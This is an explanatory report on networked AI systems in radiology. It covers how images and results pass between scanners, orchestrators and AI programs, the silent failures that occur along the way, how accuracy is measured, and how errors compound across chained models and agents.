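# Networked AI systems in radiology: robustness, security, accuracy, reliability, and why their reasoning is hard to inspect

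## What a networked radiology AI system is and what is asked of it

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body to diagnose disease and guide treatment. Its main tools are X-ray films, ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from X-ray readings taken at many angles. Artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology mostly means software trained on large numbers of labelled images to do one narrow job, such as finding a bleed in a head scan or outlining a kidney. Hospitals at first ran these programs individually. Many now run several that share scanners, archives and hospital networks, and some programs take another program's results as input. A networked radiology AI system consists of AI programs, scanners, archives and reporting tools, called components, that pass images and results to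 one another.

Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, runs one of the few such networks that their builders have described in detail. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports 17 programs written in-house, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. One of them, which measures body composition on CT, accounts for nearly four-fifths of those runs.

### One chest CT, from scanner to signed report

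An invented but ordinary case shows the components in order. A 64-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with breathlessness and chest pain. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, and orders a chest CT with contrast dye. She has a small clot. She also has an 8-millimetre nodule in the upper lobe of her right lung. Nobody was looking for the nodule, which measured 5 millimetres on a CT two years earlier.

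AI has uses in radiology before the patient reaches the scanner, including in ordering and scheduling the examination. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the pathway into nine stages, of which image acquisition is the fifth. AI for the early stages is less mature. On a nine-level scale of technical readiness, the paper puts AI for ordering at level 4 to 5 and AI for billing at 2 to 3.

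The scanner records how strongly her body weakens the X-rays at each angle, and reconstruction software computes cross-sections from the readings. One pass usually yields several sets of images, called series: thin slices and thick ones, sharp versions for the lungs and smoother ones for soft tissue. The scanner may already use AI at this stage. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) found 103 authorisations for CT systems in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of authorised AI devices. AI in such equipment typically reconstructs images, removes noise or helps to position the patient. Alshahrani suggests that radiologists may notice it less than separate software, though nobody has studied this directly. If the woman's scanner uses AI to reconstruct images or remove noise, every later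 component works from images that a model has already altered.

The scanner sends the series across the hospital network in DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images. A DICOM file contains the image and a header, whose labelled fields (tags) include the patient's identity, the scanner model, the slice thickness and a short description of the series. The files go to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores images for radiologists to view. The PACS also holds her scan from two years ago.

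The next component is the orchestrator, the software that matches studies to AI programs and sends the results where they need to go. Cook and colleagues describe Mayo's orchestrator, which detects each new study, classifies it by its tags and starts the matching workflow. It passes the location of the images to a program on a computing cluster, monitors the job until it finishes, and packages the output as a DICOM object to return to the PACS. Other hospitals buy an orchestrator. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes one commercial platform, Newton's Tree, which connects both purchased and in-house programs to the PACS, the radiology information system and the electronic health record.

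For the woman's scan, the orchestrator's rules send the contrast series to a clot detector and the thin lung series to a nodule detector. The clot detector produces a score and flags the scan if the score exceeds a threshold. The nodule detector produces a location, which a third program uses to outline the nodule, compute its diameter and compare it with the earlier scan. If the nodule detector misses the nodule, the third program cannot measure it.

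The clot flag moves her from fourteenth to second on the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next examination. Such software is common, with 86 FDA authorisations for radiological triage and notification by Alshahrani's count.

The report writer gathers the results into a draft. The simplest kind is a template with blanks; Mayo's radiologists use macros to bring measurements into their dictation software. Newer report writers compose whole sentences with a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text. They may also draw on the electronic record, which holds notes, laboratory results and earlier reports. The patient's record shows that she was treated for breast cancer eleven years ago, a fact that no image shows and that makes a growing nodule more worrying.

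Finally, the radiologist opens the images, the programs' marks on them, and the draft report. At Mayo, radiologists check the output of four of the 17 programs in a viewer where they can accept it, send it back for rework, or reject it. Imaging specialists correct the outlines from another four before a clinician inspects them. Staff look at the output of the remaining nine, but the network records no formal verdict. In the invented case, the radiologist corrects and signs the draft, the report goes into the electronic record, and the emergency doctor acts on it.

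### Why it is networked, and why it is dynamic

Some of these components depend on earlier ones, as the measuring program depends on the nodule detector. All of them depend on the same archive, orchestrator and cables, so one fault can stop several at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. A vendor can't learn about either kind of dependence by testing the nodule detector on a folder of images. No one designed most of these networks as a whole. Many departments run a mixture of platforms acquired over years, according to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, and each new connection adds maintenance and another place to attack.

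The system is also dynamic, meaning that its behaviour changes over time because its models, settings, inputs or connections change. This can happen even if none of its models keeps learning after deployment.

- Models change when manufacturers release new versions. The company Aidoc holds 35 entries on the FDA list for six product names, by Alshahrani's count, mostly because it cleared its triage software again for each new finding.
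- Settings change as well. Mayo's team refines its routing rules each time a program reaches more sites.
- Inputs change with new scanners, new scanning protocols and new patients.
- Connections change when a hospital rebuilds its infrastructure. After one such change at Mayo, images no longer reached a program that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, and the team retired it because an alternative was already in use.

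Final FDA guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer set out planned changes to a device in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The plan covers only that manufacturer's device, not the hospital's routing rules.

### What the profession asked for in 2019

Seven radiology, informatics and medical physics societies from Europe and North America issued a joint statement on AI before most radiology departments had much of it. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Geis, Brady and colleagues, 2019) summarises the statement. The societies wanted AI to be "appropriately transparent and highly dependable", with responsibility resting on the people who design and operate it.

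The word "appropriately" reflects a compromise. The societies argued that when an algorithm contributes to harm, investigators need to find out why it produced the result it did, as they would after any other medical error. But too much openness could help attackers, give away trade secrets or reveal personal data. The societies also doubted that people could understand the models by reading them directly, since deep learning models of the time already had well over 100 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Instead, they proposed showing users how consistent the results are and building in a mechanism that stops the model and alerts people when its outputs change or its certainty drops below a set level.

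The societies warned that radiology had "no defense" against altered inputs designed to fool a model, a technique long known in other fields. They also warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. They wrote that radiologists are more likely to overlook an AI tool's failure when reading quickly, and that the risks may be greater in poorer places with no local radiologist to overrule the tool. They called for continuous monitoring after installation.

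The statement makes clear that it reflects expert consensus rather than a body of evidence, because there was little experience of AI in patient care at the time. In the full text, the American College of Radiology's (ACR) *Ethics of AI in Radiology* (2019), the societies expected the technology to mature into "reliable and robust infrastructures". They foresaw systemic errors, but the questions they urged hospitals to ask are mostly about a model, its data and its users, and hardly address what passes between models. Five societies later issued practical guidance on buying, installing and monitoring AI tools, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024).

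### Accuracy, robustness, reliability and security

"Dependable" is too broad to test because it covers at least four properties, and a system can have one of them without another.

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are right on a stated population. Robustness is how well that accuracy holds when inputs differ from those the system was built and tested on. Suppose the hospital's clot detector is very accurate in tests on images from its main scanner, but begins to miss small clots when the hospital hires a mobile scanner that produces thicker slices. The detector is accurate on the main scanner's images but not robust. A system can also be robust but too inaccurate to use, for example if it finds 60% of clots on every scanner in the country.

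Reliability is the probability that the system delivers a correct, timely result each time it is called on. A system can be accurate without being reliable. At Mayo, weekly runs of a program that traces bundles of nerve fibres on brain MRI fell to zero, although nothing was wrong with the model. Someone had changed the description of the series at the scanner, so the orchestrator's rules no longer matched any images. Support staff ran the program by hand on request while the team rewrote the rules.

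Cook and colleagues distinguish technical failures, in which a program produces no output (for example, because a computer has run out of memory), from algorithmic failures, in which the program finishes normally but its output is useless. A fully reliable program avoids both, but counting completed runs detects only the technical failures. Technical failures can also cause delays. When Mayo's program for outlining the arteries of the head and neck failed, specialists drew the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44.

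Security means protecting images, models and results against theft, alteration and denial of access. Suppose the chest CT network has returned correct results on time every day for a year, but its archive accepts files from any machine that can reach it. The network is reliable but insecure, because an intruder could add or erase a nodule before any model processes the scan. Security measures can also make the network less reliable. A hospital that disconnects its archive after a suspected break-in protects the images but leaves the radiologists without results.

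### How to measure accuracy

In an invented example, the hospital runs its clot detector on 1,000 chest CTs, and a panel of radiologists later determines that 50 of the patients had a clot.

| | Clot present | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the scan | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Detector does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of patients with a clot whom the detector flags, is 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity, the share of patients without a clot whom it leaves unflagged, is 855 of 950, also 90%. A radiologist looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, which is 45 of 140, or 32%, so about two flags in three are false alarms. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who have no clot, is 855 of 860, or 99.4%.

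Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If *p* is the share of patients who have a clot, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

In the table, *p* is 5%. If the same detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a clinic where 20% of patients have a clot, its positive predictive value rises from 32% to 69%. Any statement of accuracy therefore has to include the population it applies to.

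All of these figures also depend on the operating point, the score threshold above which the detector flags a scan. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold, and the detector now flags 40 of the 50 patients with clots and only 19 of the 950 without. Sensitivity falls to 80%, specificity rises to 98%, and 68% of flags are correct. Radiologists see 76 fewer false alarms, but the detector misses five more clots. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what happens to unflagged scans. If a radiologist reads them an hour later in their normal turn, those five patients face a delay, but if nobody reads the scans closely, their clots go undiagnosed.

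The area under the curve (AUC) sums up performance over every possible threshold. An analyst plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at each threshold and measures the area beneath the curve. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a clot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC is convenient for comparing models but of limited help to a hospital, because it contains no information about the threshold in use or how many flags will be false among that hospital's patients. Published values may also be too high. If neighbouring slices from one patient end up in both the training and the test data, the score rises without any real improvement in the model. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues raise this problem about the high figures they cite,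 but they did not systematically check the studies for it.

### How much of this is in use

By June 2026 the FDA's list contained 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices, of which 1,230 (76%) were for radiology. New versions of a product appear as separate entries, and after merging them Alshahrani counts 878 distinct radiology devices. All but 18 of the 1,230 came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine* reports that 213 radiology applications had the CE mark in Europe in 2025, but this total is not comparable with the FDA's because the two registers count different things.

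FDA authorisation is weak evidence of how well a device performs in a working department. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covers the 717 radiology devices with public documents up to June 2024. Manufacturers had tested 33 of them (5%) prospectively and 56 (8%) with a human in the loop.

It is also weak evidence of use, which surveys measure better. *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* (2026) reports that 75% of UK radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' workforce census. About 58% used it to help radiologists identify features on scans and only 11% to draft reports, so the report writer in the chest CT example is still unusual in the UK.

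The number of tools per department is harder to establish, and the clearest data over time are old. Dutch departments that used AI ran an average of one product in 2020, two in 2021 and three in 2022, according to a survey covered by AuntMinnieEurope in *Which radiology AI tools are the Dutch using clinically?*, though only 33 departments responded in 2022. Mayo's 17 programs, which exclude any products it buys, are probably near the top of the range. Some networks extend far beyond one department. *Artificial Intelligence Platform Architecture for Hospital Systems* describes a single platform that serves 90 large hospitals with models for triage, detection and quality control.

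In the chest CT example above, fixed rules link the components at every step. An agent, by contrast, is a language-model program that plans its own steps, calls other tools and acts on their results. It might fetch the earlier scan unprompted, rerun a measurement that looked odd and book the follow-up appointment. *Beyond Single Systems* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of such agents for image analysis, clinical correlation, reporting, communication and scheduling, but reports that complete versions "remain largely in development". The systems it found in clinical use were more limited commercial platforms that coordinate triage, quality checks and alerts under close human supervision. These findings date from October 2025 and may be out of date, because the field moves quickly. Regulation is also unsettled. The FDA is taking comments until 19 October 2026 on a discussion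 paper that covers generative AI devices and, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, agents.

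## How images and results pass between components, and where this fails

Even a perfect nodule detector can't help the woman in the chest CT example if it never receives her scan or if its result never reaches the radiologist. Some of these failures are obvious because an error message appears, or a queue stops moving and someone calls support. In silent failures, the study looks normal on the radiologist's screen, with no sign that a program analysed the wrong images or didn't run.

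### One AI call, step by step

Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an organisation of clinicians and manufacturers, publishes "profiles" that specify how products should use standards such as DICOM together. IHE's *AI Workflow for Imaging (AIW-I)* (2020) breaks a single AI call into steps, which makes it easier to see where a call to the nodule detector could fail.

The call begins when the archive notifies other systems that the woman's images have arrived, or when a member of staff requests the analysis by hand. The requesting software then creates a task, a record that contains a code for the analysis, references to the images, a priority and the place to store the result. IHE points out that an arrival notice alone is not enough to decide which analysis to run, so hospitals need rules that also use the type of study or other information. If the notice never arrives, or no rule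 matches, the software creates no task and no component reports an error.

The requesting software also has to choose the right series, which for the nodule detector is the thin lung series. Rules often identify a series by its description, but *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that this is unreliable because vendors write the descriptions differently. If a rule matches nothing, the program doesn't run, as happened with Mayo's nerve-fibre program. Matching the wrong series can do more harm. If the rule picks a soft-tissue series with 5-millimetre slices, for example, the detector may run normally, miss the 8-millimetre nodule and return an empty result that looks like a correct negative.

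The detector then finds the task, claims it so that no other program can take it, and fetches the images. Alternatively, the orchestrator notifies the detector as soon as there is work. If the detector is offline then, it will find the task only if it later checks for missed work, and IHE makes that check optional. A broken connection normally causes an error, but a damaged image may not. Dunnmon's *Separating Hope from Hype*, an older book chapter on the pitfalls of radiology AI, lists images corrupted in transmission or storage among the engineering faults that lead to wrong predictions.

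The detector then checks whether it can use the images. IHE provides standard codes for reporting a refusal to the requesting software, with reasons such as incorrect formatting or missing images. That software is allowed to ignore the task's progress, so a person may never learn of the problem. Even a refusal that people do see may remain unexplained. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, researchers ran a commercial clot detector on 5,042 CT examinations. The software rejected 34 images, and the researchers could not investigate why, partly because this required proprietary information from the manufacturers.

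During processing, the detector may crash, in which case it should mark the task as cancelled. It may also finish without creating any result, and IHE's rules allow it to mark that task as complete. A dashboard that counts completed tasks would show a success. Dunnmon adds coding errors that load a model's internal numbers incorrectly, so that the program computes wrong answers without stopping. (A correctly installed model can also be wrong about correctly delivered images, which is a separate problem.)

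To return the result, the detector packages it as a DICOM object, labels it with the patient and study, and sends it to storage. A labelling mistake could attach the nodule to another patient's scan. If the detector can't reach the archive named in the task, IHE lets it store the result elsewhere and record the location, but a radiologist who looks only in the PACS won't see it.

The radiologist's viewer must now find the result and display it before she signs the report. If she opens the scan four minutes after it arrives and the detector takes six, she may sign without the result. The PACS might not alert her when the result arrives.

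In the last step, acknowledgement, the radiologist accepts, corrects or rejects the result. If the viewer doesn't record her choice, nobody can tell afterwards whether she rejected the nodule mark or never saw it.

### When a missing result looks like a negative one

If the radiologist opens the scan and sees no nodule marks, the detector may have examined the right series and found nothing. It may also have examined the wrong series, crashed, never started, or not yet finished. The radiologist cannot tell which of these happened unless the viewer shows it. Similarly, if the clot detector fails, the woman's scan stays fourteenth on the worklist, where a negative result would also have left it.

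A second profile, IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), partly addresses the problem. A program that checks for a finding and doesn't detect it can record a coded statement that the finding is absent. A radiologist who sees that statement knows that the program ran and finished.

IHE considered several ways to code an absent finding, and a poor choice could have caused clinical errors. One option was to record a collapsed lung as a finding and then add a second entry marking it as absent. Software that read the first entry but missed the second would turn a negative result into a positive one. IHE instead required a single entry with the negative in its label, in the form "Finding Absent = collapsed lung".

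The code doesn't show why a result is missing. IHE decided to keep failure messages out of the results, and so out of the patient's medical record. For example, a patient's X-ray study should not contain a note that a program didn't run because it only works on CTs. Details of failures belong in the workflow records, which IHE suggests viewers should be able to query. A radiologist will learn about a failed run while reading only if the viewer's manufacturer has built that query. The code also doesn't help if the detector analysed the wrong series, because it will indicate just as clearly that there is no nodule.

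### What the standards fix and what they leave open

DICOM has formats for results as well as images. A structured report holds coded findings, measurements and positions instead of pixels. A segmentation marks which pixels belong to a structure, such as a nodule. IHE requires viewers that follow its results profile to display both, along with maps that give each pixel a value. It also selects one general template for structured reports, TID 1500, so that manufacturers don't have to adapt their viewers to every new algorithm.

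The profile deliberately excludes screenshots. A radiologist can read "8 mm" on a screenshot, but a database or a report writer needs the measurement as data. However, not all PACS viewers support structured reports and segmentations, according to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and some systems still rely on screenshots or a vendor's own overlays. Where connections are incomplete, staff may fall back on PDFs and external portals, which *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* associates with delays, errors and lost metadata.

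Results also have to move from the imaging archive to the electronic health record, which increasingly uses HL7 FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data over the web in small units called resources. A nodule's diameter would fit in a resource called an Observation. IHE's results profile doesn't specify how to convert a DICOM finding into an Observation or how to submit it to the health record. Vendors or hospitals have to write that conversion themselves, so two hospitals could record the same nodule differently.

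The workflow profile leaves a similar gap at the start of the call, because it doesn't require any particular set of codes for naming an analysis. The requesting software, the orchestrator and the AI program must therefore be set up beforehand to use the same set. Under IHE Europe's instructions for vendors preparing for product testing, vendors can describe the algorithm in a PDF or Word document, and can suggest a code if none of the listed ones applies. An orchestrator can't easily configure itself from such a document, so somebody has to read it and write the rules.

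IHE initially set aside how to record a radiologist's verdict on a result, though it called the matter important. It has since drafted a separate profile for this, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)*. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) presents AIRA alongside the workflow and results profiles as part of one reporting process. These standards are still young. IHE's page for *AI Results* lists that profile as a trial implementation, the stage at which vendors try out a specification before it becomes final.

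### Several tools, several meanings of "urgent"

None of these standards defines what counts as urgent. IHE lists factors that might move a scan up the worklist, including the type of finding, its severity and the model's confidence, but each hospital sets its own policy, and how results are converted into priority signals depends on the product.

Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who opens a chest CT flagged for a nodule. One tool has written its findings into the PACS, another has posted a risk score in its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. Each tool defines urgency differently, and their results arrive at different points in the reading. The article draws on an interview with the head of a company that sells a platform for combining such tools, so it illustrates the problem but is poor evidence of how common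 it is.

In the woman's case, the clot detector might mark her scan "urgent" in its own worklist because she needs treatment within hours. The nodule program might mark the same scan "high" in the PACS because she needs a follow-up within weeks. A radiologist who works from the PACS list sees only the "high" flag. If a colleague clears the "urgent" flag without reading the whole scan, one list shows that she has been dealt with and the other shows that she hasn't.

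Putting all the flags on one screen would help, but the radiologist would still have to compare them. IHE notes that one standard list of severity terms has three levels and another has seven, and that neither has defined thresholds. One vendor's "moderate" may therefore be another's "severe". Confidence scores are also hard to compare. IHE's committee recorded "Don't know" as its answer to how algorithms should encode confidence, and left the choice to developers. It also observed that some users take a precise score more literally than they should. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues warn that differences in prioritisation logic can also affect how people interpret AI outputs.

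### How often studies go unprocessed

*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* provides the clearest measurements of routing. It describes a program that checks abdominal CTs from several sites for excess liver fat, and compares the system's activity over 60 days with a separate search of the reporting database.

| Stage | Studies | Share of potentially eligible studies |
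|---|---|---|
| Billing codes suggest the study is eligible | 3,178 | 100% |
| Study reaches the AI server | 2,697 | 85% |
| Study passes the technical check and the program processes it | 991 | 31% |

The orchestrator rejected 1,706 studies because their slices were too thick, too thin or uneven. Many of these rejections may have been correct, since a model shouldn't analyse images it wasn't built for. The 481 studies that never reached the server are more worrying, because a server log could not have included them. They were found only through the separate database search. Some may not have been suitable, though, since billing codes are only a rough guide to eligibility.

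For the studies that did get through, the average time from the start of transfer to the delivery of results was 2.8 minutes, and 94.9% took less than five minutes. The slowest took 46.5 minutes. A delay that long hardly matters when measuring liver fat, but a clot detector's results might arrive after the radiologist has finished reading the scan.

Other published rates are harder to interpret. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, gives technical failure rates of 1.9% to 5.2% for different brain-bleed products. These figures are second-hand, and a count of failed runs may leave out scans that never reached the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI* reports that PACS incompatibility affected 71% of sites and that differences in DICOM headers caused failures in 43% of initial deployment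 attempts. The review covers only seven implementation studies, and the percentages match five out of seven and three out of seven, so they may describe only a few hospitals.

Teams often don't plan to collect such data. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes the introduction of a spine-fracture detector in hospitals in England and Wales and reports that there was no plan to measure staff response times, meetings or emails.

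### The NHS breast screening study

In the breast screening programme of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), two people read each mammogram, and further review settles disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Google system could replace the second reader. Part of the study ran the system on new cases at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024, without affecting anyone's care.

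Getting images to the AI went well. A relay computer inside the hospital checked the national screening software for new clinic lists, fetched the mammograms, replaced the women's identities with codes and sent the images to the AI in the cloud. The median time from screening to a completed AI reading was 17.7 minutes, compared with 2.08 days for the first human reading.

The national software had no function for automatically writing an AI result into a woman's record. It also required a reason for every recall, which the AI didn't provide. Eight of the nine screening services interviewed used paper worksheets to show which reading step came next, and an AI system can't use these. Staff valued the worksheets as a safeguard against sending out the wrong result, so replacing them would also mean replacing that check.

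The AI could not process every case either. The study included 9,266 of 10,878 cases, leaving out about 15%. This is not a technical failure rate, because the automatic exclusions covered women with breast implants and those in high-risk screening, as well as studies with invalid DICOM files or with missing or extra views. All these women would still need a second reading, so Kelly and colleagues concluded that services must still be able to call on a human second reader. The network would also need a dependable way to identify these cases, because if the AI skipped a mammogram and no one noticed, the woman would get only one reading.

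### The availability of a chain

Even components that rarely fail can add up to a network that fails fairly often. Suppose the woman's nodule measurement reaches the draft report only if six components are working: the hospital network, the archive, the orchestrator, the nodule detector, the measuring program and the report writer. Suppose too that each is up 99.5% of the time, which means it is down for just under two days a year. Measured downtime for radiology AI networks is hard to find, so this figure is an assumption. If the components fail independently, the probability that all six are up at a given moment is

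0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 = 0.995^6 ≈ 0.970.

Some part of the chain is therefore down about 3% of the time, or roughly 11 days a year.

The chain's total downtime depends on how the failures overlap. If all six components ran on one server and failed only when it did, the chain would be down for just under two days a year, but every other program on that server would stop too. A second orchestrator that failed independently and could take over immediately would cut the chain's downtime from 11 days a year to about nine. The gain would be smaller if both orchestrators depended on the same power supply.

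The calculation counts only downtime. An orchestrator that runs all year with a faulty routing rule counts as 100% available, even if it sends every thin-slice chest CT to the wrong program.

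## How errors combine across several models

The network can produce a wrong report even when every component is running. The combined effect of mistakes is harder to calculate than total downtime, because a later program may ignore, correct or worsen an earlier program's mistake.

### Models in sequence

Salehi and colleagues calculate that if five agents work one after another and each is right 95% of the time, the whole sequence is right about 77% of the time (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). This assumes, though they don't say so, that every stage must be right, that the stages make mistakes independently, and that no later stage repairs an earlier mistake. Real networks can break all of these assumptions.

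Some stages don't affect the result in question. Suppose the five programs in the chest CT example are the reconstruction software, the clot detector, the nodule detector, the measuring program and the report writer. A mistake by the clot detector doesn't change the advice about the nodule, so only four stages count, and the chance that all four are right is 0.95^4, or about 81%. Small mistakes may not matter either. If the measuring program gives 8.2 millimetres instead of 8.0, the follow-up advice will probably be the same.

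The programs also tend to make mistakes on the same patients. A patient who breathes in during the scan, for example, blurs the image for every program. A sequence of five programs, each right on 95% of scans, would be right on 95% if they all failed on the same scans and on 75% if no two failed on the same scan. The figure of 77% is therefore close to the worst result that five such programs can produce.

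But 95% accuracy may be too high an estimate for a stage inside a network. A vendor may have tested the measuring program on nodules that radiologists marked, whereas in the hospital it receives the nodule detector's marks, some of which are off-centre. If the first stage is right 95% of the time but each of the four later stages is right only 90% of the time on the inputs it receives in the hospital, the whole sequence is right 0.95 × 0.90^4 ≈ 62% of the time.

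Repairs push the figure back up. Let *a* be the probability that a result is right when it reaches a stage, *c* the probability that the stage leaves a right result right, and *r* the probability that it repairs a wrong one. After that stage, the probability that the result is right is

*c* × *a* + *r* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose each model in a chain has a probability *c* = 0.95 of keeping a correct result correct, and each model after the first has a probability *r* of repairing a wrong one. Five stages then give a correct final result 77% of the time if *r* = 0, and 87% of the time if *r* = 0.3. As the chain gets longer, accuracy falls toward zero without repairs, but with them it levels off at *r* / (1 − *c* + *r*), which is about 86% here. Adding a checking stage helps only if it repairs more results than it spoils.

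A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a sequence of models is more likely to miss disease or raise false alarms. Suppose a hospital has a second clot detector that re-examines only the scans flagged by the first, and the orchestrator raises an alert only if both flag the scan. If each detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and their mistakes are independent, the pair has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99.75%. Compared with one detector, the pair misses nearly twice as many clots but raises one-twentieth as many false alarms.

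### Extra stages in chest X-ray reading

Experiments can test whether added stages correct more errors than they introduce. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Tests and Decision-Time Routing for Chest X-ray Vision-Language Models*, tested three vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. In the simpler set-up, the model named the findings on a chest X-ray in a single step. In the longer one, it listed what it could see, suggested possible diagnoses from the list, reviewed those from the viewpoint of an internal medicine doctor, and then reconciled the two opinions. The team calls this a multi-agent workflow, although the same model performs every step.

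They used three styles of instruction and two sets of 50 X-rays, half of them normal. One set came from the public MIMIC-CXR collection and the other from a private source. There were 36 configurations, forming 18 pairs that differed only in whether the model worked in one step or four. The main score was macro F1, which averages F1 over all findings so that rare ones count as much as common ones. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1.

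The four-step version scored higher in 12 of the 18 pairs and lower in the other 6. The table shows the largest gain, the largest loss and one case in between.

| Model, instructions and X-rays | Macro F1, one step | Macro F1, four steps | Abnormal X-rays with at least one correct finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, detailed, public | 0.138 | 0.335 | 20% → 56% |
| MedGemma-4B, detailed, public | 0.239 | 0.188 | 40% → 32% |
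| CheXagent, labels only, private | 0.457 | 0.118 | 80% → 12% |

A longer workflow can correct a model's error or introduce one, as two cases show. One patient had an enlarged heart and fluid in and around the lungs. MedGemma-27B labelled the X-ray normal in one step, but found the enlarged heart and the fluid in the lungs in four steps. Another patient had an enlarged heart and clear lungs. CheXagent identified the enlarged heart in one step, but the longer workflow changed the answer to "normal". According to Yang and colleagues, the final step tends to default to "normal" when the earlier steps disagree.

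A hospital could easily overlook this kind of harm. In the CheXagent example, the share of X-rays with exactly the right set of labels rose from 46% to 50% because the four-step version called every normal X-ray normal. Anyone who looked only at that number would have concluded that the extra steps helped, even though the model had stopped finding most of the disease.

With 50 X-rays in each set, the exact scores are uncertain, but the swings are too large and inconsistent to support a general rule that more agents are better. The team proposes letting software decide case by case whether to use the longer workflow, but the results don't yet show that this works. The best rule that looked practical chose the longer workflow when the first answer had nothing in common with the correct labels, and a hospital wouldn't have those labels. A router trained on the data scored 0.162 with MedGemma-27B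 on the public X-rays, compared with 0.335 for always using four steps.

*MEISSA* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for choosing case by case. The team trained a small medical agent to decide when to call tools such as an X-ray classifier or a report generator. On a benchmark of 2,500 chest X-ray questions, always answering directly gave 54.2% accuracy and always using tools gave 45.9%. The agent reached 62.8% when it chose for itself, and it answered 72% of the questions directly. Picking the better option for each question in hindsight would have given 63.2%. The team attributes the low accuracy of always using tools to overlong inputs and to tool outputs that misled the agent on easy questions. Small models may be especially prone to these problems, since the much larger Gemini-3-flash scored 72.7% while taking about four actions per question.

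Chen and colleagues also corrupted what the tools sent back. The tools returned new images, such as an enlarged region or a highlighted structure, and the test included only questions for which the agent normally used them. On one set of questions about radiology images, accuracy was 67.1% with working tools, 66.3% with the tools switched off, and 57.8% when random images replaced the tools' real ones. Wrong results therefore reduced accuracy much more than missing ones. The same may be true of a report writer that receives the wrong patient's nodule measurement instead of an error message.

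The agent did sometimes recover from a tool's error. In one example, a report generator missed a dense mass, but two other tools found it and the agent used their findings. In another, a tool described a ventilator and a pulse oximeter that weren't in the image, and the agent rejected the description after two other tools found nothing abnormal. These are selected examples, so they show that recovery is possible but not how often it happens. Both recoveries also depended on other tools being right.

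For now, a person usually has the last chance to correct an error. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 300 studies of medical agents and found that no current system was fully autonomous. It lists cascade failures, in which one component's mistake sets off others, among the open risks. A radiologist who checks the final report has her own values of *c* and *r*, and automation bias lowers *r*.

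### AI upstream of AI

The cleaner images that a scanner's own AI produces may help or hinder the detectors that receive them. Heavy smoothing could blend a faint nodule into the lung around it, and leftover noise could turn into something that looks like a nodule. Detectors learn from images with a particular grain and sharpness, so the new texture could shift their scores even if radiologists see no difference. The hospital's existing threshold would then give a different sensitivity and specificity.

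Common measures of image quality can't rule this out. *Assessing the performance of CT image denoisers using Laguerre-Gauss Channelized Hotelling Observer* (Kc, 2024) evaluated learned denoisers for low-dose CT at the FDA. The denoisers raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio by 2.4 to 3.8 decibels over the untreated low-dose images, which corresponds to a reduction of roughly 42% to 58% in the average squared difference from a normal-dose image. The structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, rose by 0.05 to 0.11.

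Both measures cover the whole image, and a small nodule takes up very little of it. A typical CT slice has 512 × 512 pixels. If each is 0.7 millimetres wide, an 8-millimetre nodule covers about 100 of them, or 0.04%. A denoiser could erase the nodule and still score well by cleaning up everything else. Kc warns that clean, pleasing images may not match normal-dose ones in diagnostic quality. Kc therefore also measured how detectable lesions were, using a mathematical observer, which is a formula for judging from the pixel values whether a lesion is present. This test is closer to what a hospital needs to know, although the observer isn't a clinical nodule detector.

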